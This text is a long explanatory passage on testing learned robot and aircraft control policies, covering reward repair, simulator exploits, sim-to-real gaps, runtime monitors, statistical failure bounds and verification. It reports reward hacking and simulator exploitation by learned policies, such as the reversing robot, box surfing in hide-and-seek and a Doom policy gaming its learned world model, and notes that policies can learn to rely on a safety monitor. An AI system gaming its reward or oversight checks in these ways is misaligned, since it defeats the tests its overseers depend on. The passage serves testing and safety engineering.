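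The method has to estimate the best possible return, and the estimate can be wrong. In a harder task with keys and chests, one regret-based method that estimated this return from past attempts did worse than ordinary random training. Regret-based methods also assume that the reward is right in the unusual mazes. With the example robot's reward, such a method would train the robot to reverse in every kind of room.

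More variety can reduce performance if each new condition appears with only one task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task a different position. One policy's success rate in new combinations of task and position fell to zero. On the physical arm, they added demonstrations of a third object seen from both cameras. This raised the success rate from 20 to 75 percent and ended the confusion between tasks.

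Another option is to remove the input that carries the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) warns that other tasks may need that input, and describes a system that ignores the robot's wrist camera only while the gripper is closed.

### Repairing the example robot's reward

The tests trace the example robot's reversing to its reward, so the designers have to change the formula. Their first idea is to reward only forward speed:

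r = v − 5c

Since v is negative in reverse, the reversing drive now earns −30. But the robot can still earn 30 by driving in tight circles on open floor, while the careful drive earns 18. Knox and colleagues describe circling as a common loophole in rewards for progress.

The new formula also penalises some reversing that the designers want, so it could produce a robot that parks in corners. Suppose the robot has driven all the way into a dead end that is 1 metre deep and too narrow to turn in. Backing out at full speed takes two seconds and loses the robot 1 point, which takes another two seconds of forward driving to regain. With less than four seconds of the episode left, the robot scores higher by staying put. Early in training it may stay put with much more time left, because it does not yet drive well enough to gain from leaving.

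A better formula would reward what the designers want the movement to achieve. Suppose they divide the floor into half-metre squares, give 1 point for each square the robot enters for the first time, and deduct 5 points for every contact the simulator measures on any side. The table compares the three rewards, using invented numbers of squares.

| Drive | Original reward | Forward speed only | New squares and all contacts |
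|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, forward | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| Fast, forward | 10 | 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Fast, in reverse | 30 | −30 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Fast, in a circle | 30 | 30 | 8 |

The careful drive finally comes first, and backing out of a corner loses only time. But the table contains only drives that somebody has already thought of. Under the new formula, a robot that weaves along the line between two rows of squares enters nearly twice as many squares as one that drives straight down the middle of a row. The policy may not discover this, but a tester should look for weaving in the next batch of recordings.

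Some repairs do work the first time. When Whidden required screens to differ more to count as new, the Pokémon-playing agent left the flowers and explored the rest of the map.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues set their game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with boxes, walls and ramps that players could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders had a head start.

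In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. In Packt Hub's summary of the researchers' findings, the hiders ran off with a box instead, and this happened rarely. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty of 10 for players who went too far outside it.

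That ended the running, and the teams began to compete in ways the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls. After 10 million more, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

But the players also found new faults in the simulator. Hiders learned to put a ramp out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the same wall that had stopped an earlier exploit.

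Baker and colleagues expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not the surfing.

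In the published experiment, the hiders themselves stopped the surfing by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. A household robot has no opponents to block its exploits, so its engineers would have to find and fix the fault.

About 270 million episodes passed between the locked ramps and the surfing, so a tester who inspected the players after 110 million episodes would have seen sensible behaviour and might have approved the simulator for longer training.

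### Testing again after a repair

Every change to the reward, the simulator or the training conditions produces a different policy, so the old test results no longer apply. The tester has to rerun the whole test suite, including the scenario that exposed the fault, and then watch a new sample of runs. Exploits can appear late in training, so the sample should come from the fully trained policy that the engineers intend to release. The behaviour that started the investigation also needs a written criterion, such as a limit on how much of a run the robot may spend circling, so that later tests can detect it without anyone watching.

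Continuing to train the old policy with the repaired reward can save time, but the policy may keep some of what it learned before. Brown and Young trained policies to reach one object and then retrained them to reach another. In mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects, the retrained policies still tended to favour features of the first object, even those the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, the policies relied more on the shared feature and learned less about the new feature.

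The mazes were small, and nobody has shown how strongly the effect applies to robots. If it applies to the example robot, a policy retrained to drive forward might behave well in all the training rooms but reverse again in a room unlike any of them. The tester can check by training a second policy from scratch on the repaired reward and running both in unfamiliar rooms. If only the retrained policy reverses, the old training is the likely cause, and the engineers should release the one trained from scratch.

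## Moving tests from the simulator to the machine

A repaired policy that passes every test in the simulator can still fail on the real machine. Suppose the example robot has learned to brake when a chair is 15 centimetres away. It needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second, so the simulated robot never touches the chair. The real robot's sensor, computer and motors might together take a tenth of a second to respond. The robot travels 5 centimetres in that time, which leaves 10 centimetres for braking, so it hits the chair at about 0.22 metres per second.

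Simulators often leave out delays like this. They also simplify contact, typically by treating wheels, floors and furniture as rigid and describing friction with a single number. If the robot brakes half as hard on real tiles, its stopping distance doubles to 25 centimetres. A simulated distance sensor usually returns the exact distance, whereas a real one may miss a glass door.

These errors can also make a policy fail in the simulator when it would work on the machine. A rigid carpet edge might stop the simulated robot, while the real carpet would flatten under its wheels. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares real and simulated results for policies that control robot arms. One policy, π0, stacked dishes successfully in 100 percent of real runs but only 34 percent of simulated ones, so an engineer who trusted the simulator would have looked for a fault that the real robot did not have.

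Measuring the delay, friction and sensor error on the real machine helps with both problems. The engineer can then vary the simulated values around those measurements from run to run. If a policy passes only at one exact value of friction, it will probably fail on a real floor.

### A policy trained inside a learned game

Some simulators are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. Nobody wrote down their rules, so an engineer cannot check them for simplifications.

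The Doom policy described earlier, which kept the monsters from launching fireballs, learned entirely inside such a network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained the network to predict the next image and whether the player would die. They then trained the policy in the network, and its score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100.

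Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the network only approximated the game, and that such a policy usually fails because it visits situations unlike those in the recordings. The policy also received the network's internal state as input, so it could exploit information that a player doesn't see on the screen.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the network adds to its predictions. The table shows the average scores of policies trained at different temperatures.

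| Temperature | Score inside the network | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the policy could score well without learning to dodge. It had the highest score of any policy in the simulated game but the lowest in the real one, where it did slightly worse than random play. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the network's errors harder to exploit, but at 1.30 the simulated game became so difficult that the policy learned less.

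### Learned simulators for robots

Robot developers now also train policies in learned simulators, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the exploitation of small simulator errors as a well-known failure of this approach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that a learned model is uncertain where data are scarce, and that a policy trained only inside it gets no real experience to correct the errors. Hand-written physics also has exploitable errors, as box-surfing in hide-and-seek showed, but a learned simulator can leave out entire kinds of events too.

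*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives a possible example. Singh rebuilt a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using the 200 seconds of recorded walking that its developers had released. The robot never falls in that recording, so the rebuilt simulators had no falls to learn from. Singh then trained policies in them and ran those policies in a conventional physics simulator. Every simulator that Singh had trained from scratch gave policies that fell or stood still.

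Checking a learned simulator's short-term predictions may not reveal this problem. Singh further trained 18 copies of the published simulator on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. A more promising check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each simulator. That result comes from a secondary test on one robot and one gait. Singh tested the policies in a physics simulator rather than on hardware, and that simulator may have errors of its own.

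### How well simulated results predict real ones

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) measured the gap directly for the SO-101, a low-cost 3D-printed robot arm. Hickok built a simulated copy of the arm and its surroundings, then tested five systems on tasks such as putting objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. Four were policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

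Each system attempted the same 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the real arm. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view of the real table. An operator scored the real runs by the simulator's rules.

| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
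| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 (67%) | 24 (53%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 (56%) | 11 (24%) |
| π0.5 | 22 (49%) | 8 (18%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 (24%) | 7 (16%) |

The five systems ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the real arm. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. But the last two systems differed by a single run on the real arm, so testing on another 45 layouts could easily reverse their order.

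Success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real arm. Of the 126 runs that succeeded in simulation, 57 (45 percent) failed on the real arm. Of the 99 that failed in simulation, only 10 succeeded on the real arm. A simulated failure therefore predicted the real result much better than a simulated success did. Hickok attributes much of the trouble with the bin tasks to the real bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but only three of the nine real ones.

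The dish-stacking results show that simulated success rates are not always an upper limit on real ones, though Hickok's recommendation to treat them as one may be sensible for this arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes another simulator, which generates video of what a robot would do. It predicted fairly well which conditions would be hard for a policy, with a correlation of 0.86, but underestimated the policy's success. Agreement in one setup also may not carry over to another. Hickok cites a retest of SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark that had earlier ranked real policies well. In the retest, its ranking agreed only weakly with new results from real robots.

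An engineer therefore needs some paired runs for the particular robot and simulator, and can also use them to correct the simulated figures. Suppose the example robot succeeds in 60 percent of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 40 paired runs the simulated success rate is 20 points higher than the real one. Subtracting that difference gives a simple corrected estimate of 40 percent. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a more careful method, SureSim, which also calculates a margin of error. When the simulated and real outcomes of the paired runs were poorly correlated, adding simulated runs made SureSim's estimate no more precise than one from the real runs alone.

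### Five stages of testing

Paired runs put a real machine at risk, so engineers usually add real components gradually. At each stage they look for faults that could not appear in the previous one. Before testing starts, they set the condition for moving to the next stage.

In software-only testing, the policy and the simulated robot run on an ordinary computer. These tests can reveal a faulty reward or a bad decision at almost no cost. The policy moves to the next stage when it meets every written requirement in every listed scenario, including runs with realistic delays and sensor errors, and the engineers have explained any odd behaviour.

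**The real computer with a simulated body.** The policy now runs on the robot's own computer, which exchanges signals with a simulator instead of motors and sensors. The new faults are late calculations, lost messages and mismatched units. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft component that sends a speed in feet per second to one that expects knots. A command of 300 feet per second would be read as 300 knots, which is 69 percent faster.

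They also want engineers to check that the flight computer has time both to run the controller and to record its data. Passing depends on the longest calculation time with recording switched on, not the average. If the example robot chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds and its calculations take 0.04 seconds on average, a single calculation of 0.3 seconds still lets it travel 15 centimetres on an old command.

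**Restrained or slowed hardware.** The engineers first run the robot with its wheels off the floor, then on the floor with a speed limit of perhaps 0.1 metres per second. These tests can reveal reversed wiring, weak brakes, wheel slip and sensor noise. A slow test can also hide a fault, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and at 0.1 metres per second the robot needs only half a centimetre to brake. The engineers should raise the speed in steps, and only when the measured stopping distance at the current speed matches the simulator's prediction. The speed limit can also cause odd behaviour, because the training may never have included cases where the policy commands 0.5 metres per second and observes 0.1.

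At an enclosed site, the robot runs at full speed in a furnished room without people. Faults that involve several parts of the system at once can now appear, such as a low battery that weakens the brakes on a ramp. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used an enclosed cage to test policies for inspecting a satellite, with no further training after the simulator. Small drones flew the paths that the policies chose, scaled down to fit the cage, and a separate safety system kept the drones from hitting each other or the walls.

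The policies coped with real disturbances, but a cage still simplifies some things. A motion-capture system measured each drone's position, whereas a spacecraft would have to rely on its own sensors. For the example robot, the condition for leaving the enclosed room could be that it completes an agreed number of runs without breaking a requirement, and that the engineers can explain every emergency stop. (How many runs are enough is a statistical question for the next section.)

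In open operation, the robots work in real homes, which contain people, pets and objects that nobody put on the scenario list. Engineers can start with a few supervised robots in limited areas, so that one unforeseen situation does not affect a whole fleet. They add robots or areas after a fixed period without a serious failure or an unexplained intervention. If they change the policy, the new version goes back to the first stage.

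### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified to let experimental software fly it. In September 2023, learned control systems flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The tests were part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with the Air Force Test Pilot School.

Reinforcement learning had already outperformed people in a simulated dogfighting contest called AlphaDogfight. Hobbs and colleagues planned a related flight test in which the team would simulate every scenario before flying it. Public accounts of the real dogfights don't report how many simulated flights came first or how well those flights predicted the real ones.

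Kohler (2024) gives the Air Force's account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks in which the two aircraft flew nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision.

Safety pilots in the X-62A could disconnect the software, but 1.1 seconds leaves little time to notice a problem and react. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft also automatically confines experiments to a small part of what it can do, and returns control to the pilot if a measurement such as the roll angle passes a limit.

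The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, they sometimes produced a new version within a day. This let them correct faults quickly, but it also meant that the flights tested different versions of the controller, so a safe flight with one version is only indirect evidence about the next.

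Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the aircraft also never violated human norms for safe flight. These results are encouraging, but Kohler does not say whether any automatic protection intervened. Officials also withheld the win-loss record on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot judge how well the learned pilots fought. The school's commandant said there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

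### Deriving test hazards

Hobbs and colleagues show how a team can work out what might go wrong before building anything. They analysed a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a neural network would steer one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A runtime monitor would keep the wingman from hitting the lead aircraft or leaving the test area.

Their method starts from losses and works back to causes:

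1. List the losses that nobody would accept. They chose five, including injury, damage to an aircraft and failure to achieve the goals of the test.
2. List the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as flying too close to another aircraft.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint, such as a minimum separation.
4. Draw every component that gives or receives commands, including the people.
5. For each signal, consider what happens if it is wrong for the situation, missing, too early or late, or lasts too long or too short a time.
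6. Find out how each unsafe signal could arise, and write a requirement to prevent it.

A late command from the monitor could let the wingman fly too close to the lead aircraft. The command might be late because the monitor's calculation overruns its time slot, so Hobbs and colleagues require the calculation to finish within part of the slot. A tester can check this timing on the real computer before anyone flies.

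One unsafe signal for the example robot is a command to reverse when somebody is standing behind it. This could happen because the robot has no rear sensor, because its sensor reading is out of date, or because the motor software turned a forward command into a reverse one. Each cause needs a different test, even though the accident would look the same.

Their list of hazards also includes losing the test data, because the team would then have to repeat the flight and expose the pilots to its risks again.

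The plan also makes the flights themselves safer, because the lead aircraft can be a computer simulation on the ground that sends position signals to the real wingman. If the controller flies the wingman into the lead aircraft's position, the two cannot collide.

In some flights, a scripted controller would replace the neural network to test the monitor, probably because a script can fly the aircraft straight at the edge of the test area on command and repeat this after a repair. A well-trained network might never go near the edge, and a fault in the monitor could then go unnoticed. The team would still need flights with the network, because it may produce combinations of commands that nobody thought to script.

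### What a runtime monitor does to the evidence

The monitor in Have Leash changes the network's commands as little as it can. If u_des is the command that the network wants, the monitor sends

u_act = argmin over u of ‖u_des − u‖², subject to u keeping the aircraft safe

The monitor replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one and passes a safe command through unchanged. Suppose the example robot is reversing at 0.5 metres per second towards a wall 4.5 centimetres away. It can stop before the wall only if it is moving at 0.3 metres per second or less, so a monitor that had been working throughout would already have cut its speed to 0.3.

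The monitor prevents accidents, but it also makes a bad policy harder to recognise, because the collision count leaves out the collisions it prevented. Suppose two policies each complete 1,000 runs without a collision, but the monitor prevented a collision in two of the first policy's runs and in 600 of the second's. If the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the expected number of collisions per 1,000 runs is 0.002 for the first policy and 0.6 for the second, which is 300 times as many.

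Engineers have to log every intervention by the monitor. In the Have Leash plan, the recorder stores the inputs and outputs of both the network and the monitor, and whether the monitor is active. A tester can then compare the two outputs to calculate the size of each correction and distinguish a slight reduction in speed from an emergency stop.

The engineers also need to test the policy in simulation with the monitor switched off. They can start these runs from the logged situations where the monitor stepped in, to see whether the policy would have recovered without help. If it would have crashed, the clean record on hardware is due to the monitor. The simulator's errors affect these runs too, but doing the same test on hardware would risk crashing the real robot.

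A monitor that runs during training can make the problem worse. The example robot loses points only when it touches something. If the monitor prevents every contact, the policy never receives that penalty and may learn to drive at furniture and rely on the monitor to slow it down. One remedy is to subtract points each time the monitor corrects the policy. Hobbs and colleagues planned to fly one network trained with a monitor and one trained without, which would show whether this effect matters in practice.

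The monitor can also intervene when there is no danger, or issue an unsafe command because a position report is wrong. Hobbs and colleagues call for limits on both missed dangers and false alarms. Their plan keeps the aircraft's own automatic protection and a safety pilot as backups.

### Flight tests of a safety filter

In September 2024, a year after the dogfights, the X-62A flew with a monitor called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that it completed all 14 planned test points over five flights. A human was flying, so the tests are evidence about the monitor but not about any learned policy.

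Guardrails continually calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level turn of up to 180 degrees. The smallest safety margin during that manoeuvre is h. The system then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ) × u_pilot + λ × u_backup, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to take over. If β is 1, the backup supplies 14 percent of the command at h = 2, 61 percent at h = 0.5 and all of it at h = 0.

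The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor. In others, the pilot flew at the boundary of a restricted area, sometimes while descending towards the minimum altitude. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the restricted area.

The aircraft briefly exceeded the limits on load, the force that presses the pilot into the seat during a hard turn. The guardrails never commanded less than 0.2 g or more than 4 g, but the measured load overshot those values by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had assumed in their model that the load would approach the commanded value smoothly. The real aircraft responded in a more complicated way, which caused the overshoot. They suggest leaving a wider margin or using a more detailed model.

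The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control alternated between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. A learned policy might cause the bobbing more often than a person would, for example by changing its commands many times a second. Guardrails would therefore need further flights with the policy it was meant to supervise.

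## What a clean test record shows

Suppose engineers retrain the example robot on the repaired reward and run it in 3,000 randomly chosen simulated rooms, and it never breaks a requirement. The new policy may never fail, but a policy that fails once in 5,000 runs would also produce a clean record 55 percent of the time. The engineers therefore have to work out which failure rates the record makes unlikely.

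### The rule of three

If a policy fails with probability p on each run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual cut-off is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a policy completes n test runs without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 3,000 clean runs, that limit is about 1 in 1,000. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, no more than 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If the policy fails once in the n runs, the 95 percent limit rises to about 4.7/n.

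Engineers can also use the rule of three to decide how many runs a test stage needs. If robots fail once in 1,000 runs on average, a fleet of 10,000 that each make 20 runs a day would fail 200 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs, or about seven months for one physical robot at a minute per run. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule, its cars would have to drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles.

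The simulated humanoid described earlier fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than its training took, for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall.

The rule applies only to runs drawn at random from the conditions of use. If a falsification program tries 3,000 scenarios and finds no failure, the result is encouraging and may be stronger evidence than 3,000 random runs without a failure. But because the program selected its scenarios for difficulty, the result can't be converted into a failure rate.

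### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets testers estimate a small failure rate with fewer runs. They test hard situations more often than those situations occur in use, then correct the estimate for the difference.

Suppose the example robot will start with a chair close behind it in 1 percent of its runs in real homes, and that it hits the chair in one in ten of those runs. If it never fails otherwise, its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. A tester who doesn't know this rate could estimate it as follows:

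1. Work out how often each situation occurs in use. The chair is there in 1 percent of runs and absent in 99 percent.
2. Choose a sampling rule that favours the hard situation, such as putting the chair there in half of the tests.
3. Run the policy and record 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
4. Multiply each result by a weight, which is the situation's share of real use divided by its share of the tests. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 with the chair and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 without it.
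5. Average the weighted results.

As a formula, the estimate is

P = (1/n) × Σ W_t × C_t, where W_t = p(X_t)/q(X_t)

Here X_t is the situation in test t, and C_t is 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it passed. That situation has probability p in real use and q under the sampling rule.

In 1,000 tests, the chair is there about 500 times and the robot hits it about 50 times. Weighting each hit by 0.02 gives an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.001, which is correct. A set of 1,000 random tests would produce one failure on average, and would have a 37 percent chance of producing none. Random testing would need about 53,000 tests to match the precision of the weighted estimate.

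A real robot has more than two kinds of starting situation, so the tester needs a systematic way to decide which are hard. Uesato and colleagues used the failure predictor that had guided their search for failures. Their program draws a starting condition at random and accepts it for testing with probability √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure. It accepts a condition with f = 0.01 one time in ten and a condition with f = 0.0001 one time in a hundred, so a condition 100 times as risky gets only ten times as many tests. They prove that the square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate needs more runs but is still correct on average, provided that f is never zero where the policy can fail.

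The measure was the number of runs each method needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95 percent of the time. For the humanoid, that means an estimate between about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 37,000.

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Standing humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |
| Driving | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |

The reduction is a factor of 34 for the humanoid and about 15 for driving. To check the estimates, the researchers first had to measure the true rates with 20 million random humanoid runs and 5 million driving runs, which nobody could do on a physical robot.

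### Failures that the sampling rule overlooks

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the predictor misses a kind of failure. Suppose the example robot also hits every low footstool in its way, because its sensor scans above them. Suppose too that this happens in 0.5 percent of real runs. Its true failure rate is then 0.6 percent. The predictor rates footstools as harmless, so they appear in only one test in 100,000.

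In 1,000 tests, there is a 99 percent chance that no footstool appears, in which case the estimate stays near 0.001, a sixth of the true rate. In the other 1 percent of cases, the robot hits one footstool. That failure has a weight of 0.005/0.00001, or 500, which raises the estimate to about 0.5, as if the robot failed in half of its runs. The average over many repetitions of the whole test would be correct only if the rule sometimes picks footstools. Even then, a tester who runs the test once will almost certainly get an answer that is far too low.

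Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe some protection against it. Their predictor learned from weaker versions of the policy, so it tends to overestimate the chance of failure. For the humanoid, they used a type of network that gives higher failure probabilities to starting poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if it includes several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In the footstool example, 1,000 random runs would include about six failures, five of them with footstools, so the tester would discover the problem. Neither method is likely to reveal an overlooked failure that happens once in a million runs.

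### Independent runs and realistic conditions

The rule of three and importance sampling both assume that the runs are independent, the test conditions match the conditions of use, the policy does not change, and the oracle detects every failure.

Repeated runs can break the first assumption. Suppose the 3,000 runs took place in 30 rooms, with 100 runs in each. If the policy and simulator contain no randomness and the robot always starts from the same place in a room, it does the same thing all 100 times. The tester then has only 30 distinct runs, and the limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10. Varying the starting positions helps, but 100 runs in one room still count for less than 100 runs in different rooms.

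A mismatch between test and real conditions can matter just as much. Suppose all 3,000 runs were on level floors, while 5 percent of real runs include a ramp. The robot could fail on every ramp and still pass all the tests, so the engineers can conclude only that its overall failure rate is below about 5.1 percent. If the runs were simulated, the limit applies to the failure rate in the simulator. The robot-arm comparison described earlier shows how far that can be from the real rate.

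### When the oracle misses the failure

Let s be the share of failures that the oracle recognises. A clean record limits only the rate of recognised failures, which is s × p, so the limit on the true rate is

p < 3/(n × s)

If the oracle detects only half of all failures, 3,000 clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it detects none, the runs support no limit.

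Reward hacking can easily put a tester in that position, because the people who wrote the reward often write the pass criterion too, and may leave the same thing out of both. Suppose the engineers test the original reversing policy by counting contacts on the front bumper. The robot backs into furniture in every run, but the count stays at zero. The rule of three gives a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 runs and below 1 in a million after 3 million, although the true rate is 100 percent. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because every C_t is zero, which makes the estimate zero too.

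Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining evidence from several studies, recommends the rule of three for trials that recorded no side effects, but tells reviewers to check how thoroughly the investigators looked for them.

Engineers can partly measure s by scripting bad drives and checking whether the oracle rejects them. If it rejects all 30 scripted drives, the rule of three puts the share it misses below about 10 percent. That figure covers only the kinds of bad driving that somebody thought to script, and reward hacking often produces other kinds. Engineers therefore still need to watch a sample of passing runs, however long the clean record is.

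### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining violates the assumption that the policy stays the same. Suppose the example robot passes 3,000 runs, fails the next one, and is retrained. The new version has no test record, so its n is zero. Adding its runs to the old 3,000 would combine the records of two different policies.

More training does not always make a policy safer. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid policy at regular intervals during training and ran each one 160,000 times. Reliability did not improve steadily, and the final version was not a dependable choice. They attribute this to how rarely the policy falls late in training, which gives the learning algorithm little to learn from.

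In the same experiment, 36 of the 50 versions had never fallen by the end of a random-testing comparison, so the tester would have had to pick one of them at random. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable.

Choosing a version because of its clean test record makes that record weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose an engineer trains 20 versions, each of which fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and tests each one 3,000 times. Each version has a 5 percent chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one has a clean record is 64 percent. If the engineer releases that version, its 3,000 clean runs no longer give 95 percent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs. The engineer should test the chosen version again on new random scenarios.

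Old runs can still supply test scenarios and training data for a failure predictor, and occasionally the result of one also holds for the new policy. If the new policy would have chosen the same action at every step of a recorded run, and neither version acts at random, the run would have gone the same way. The tester can check this by feeding the recorded observations to the new policy. This check works best for policies with few possible actions. With continuous wheel speeds, retraining nearly always changes the commands slightly, and the changes add up over the run.

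### Proof as an alternative

Testing a sample of situations can't bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to zero. A mathematical proof can, at least for a model of the machine, because it covers every situation within stated ranges.

Many proofs concern a single decision by the network. For example, a tester might prove that a collision-avoidance network always advises a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The proof works with ranges of values instead of single values. Suppose one unit in the network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3. The sum 2a − b then lies between −1 and 4, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 4. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the score of each possible action. If the lowest possible score for turning is above the highest possible score for any other action, the network must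 advise a turn for every input the proof covers.

The calculated ranges are usually too wide because they include combinations of values that can't occur together. When the ranges for two actions overlap, the program splits the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation for each one. The best current tools run refined versions of this method on graphics processors.

A correct decision at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) calls proofs about the network alone "open-loop" and proofs about the network together with the physics of the system it controls "closed-loop". Test engineers generally want closed-loop proofs, which are often harder to produce.

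### Reachability analysis of a collision-avoidance system

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) builds a closed-loop proof for a simplified system modelled on early versions of ACAS X. A program first calculated a table of the best advice for 36.4 million situations, using a reward function that penalised near collisions and unnecessary alerts. The researchers then trained nine small networks, each with five layers of 25 units, to reproduce the table. This reduced storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9 percent of the time. The proof has to show that the differences are harmless.

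Reachability analysis starts from a set of situations and calculates every situation that the aircraft could get into from there. Suppose that in the starting set both aircraft are flying level and the other one is between 150 and 200 feet higher. The program first finds all the advice that the network might give anywhere in this set. Say there are two possibilities, "clear of conflict" and "descend".

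After "clear of conflict", the pilot in the model can accelerate up or down by as much as 10.7 feet per second squared. One second later, the aircraft has moved by up to 5.35 feet, so the gap is between about 145 and 205 feet. After "descend", the pilot in the model accelerates downward at 8.33 to 16.2 feet per second squared, and the gap grows to between about 154 and 208 feet over the same second. The program then works out what the network might advise in each of these two sets, and repeats the process second by second until the aircraft are due to pass each other. If no set then includes a gap of less than 100 feet, a near collision is impossible in the model.

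The sets are deliberately too large, so a safe result is reliable but an unsafe one may be a false alarm. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their vertical system and a similar one for turns are safe within stated limits on how the aircraft move. When they widened those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. The calculation can also include pilot delay and sensor error.

A closed-loop analysis can also find failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined 45 networks from an early version of the system for unmanned aircraft. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If they got back to a situation where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's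 range, an ordinary encounter could end in a near collision.

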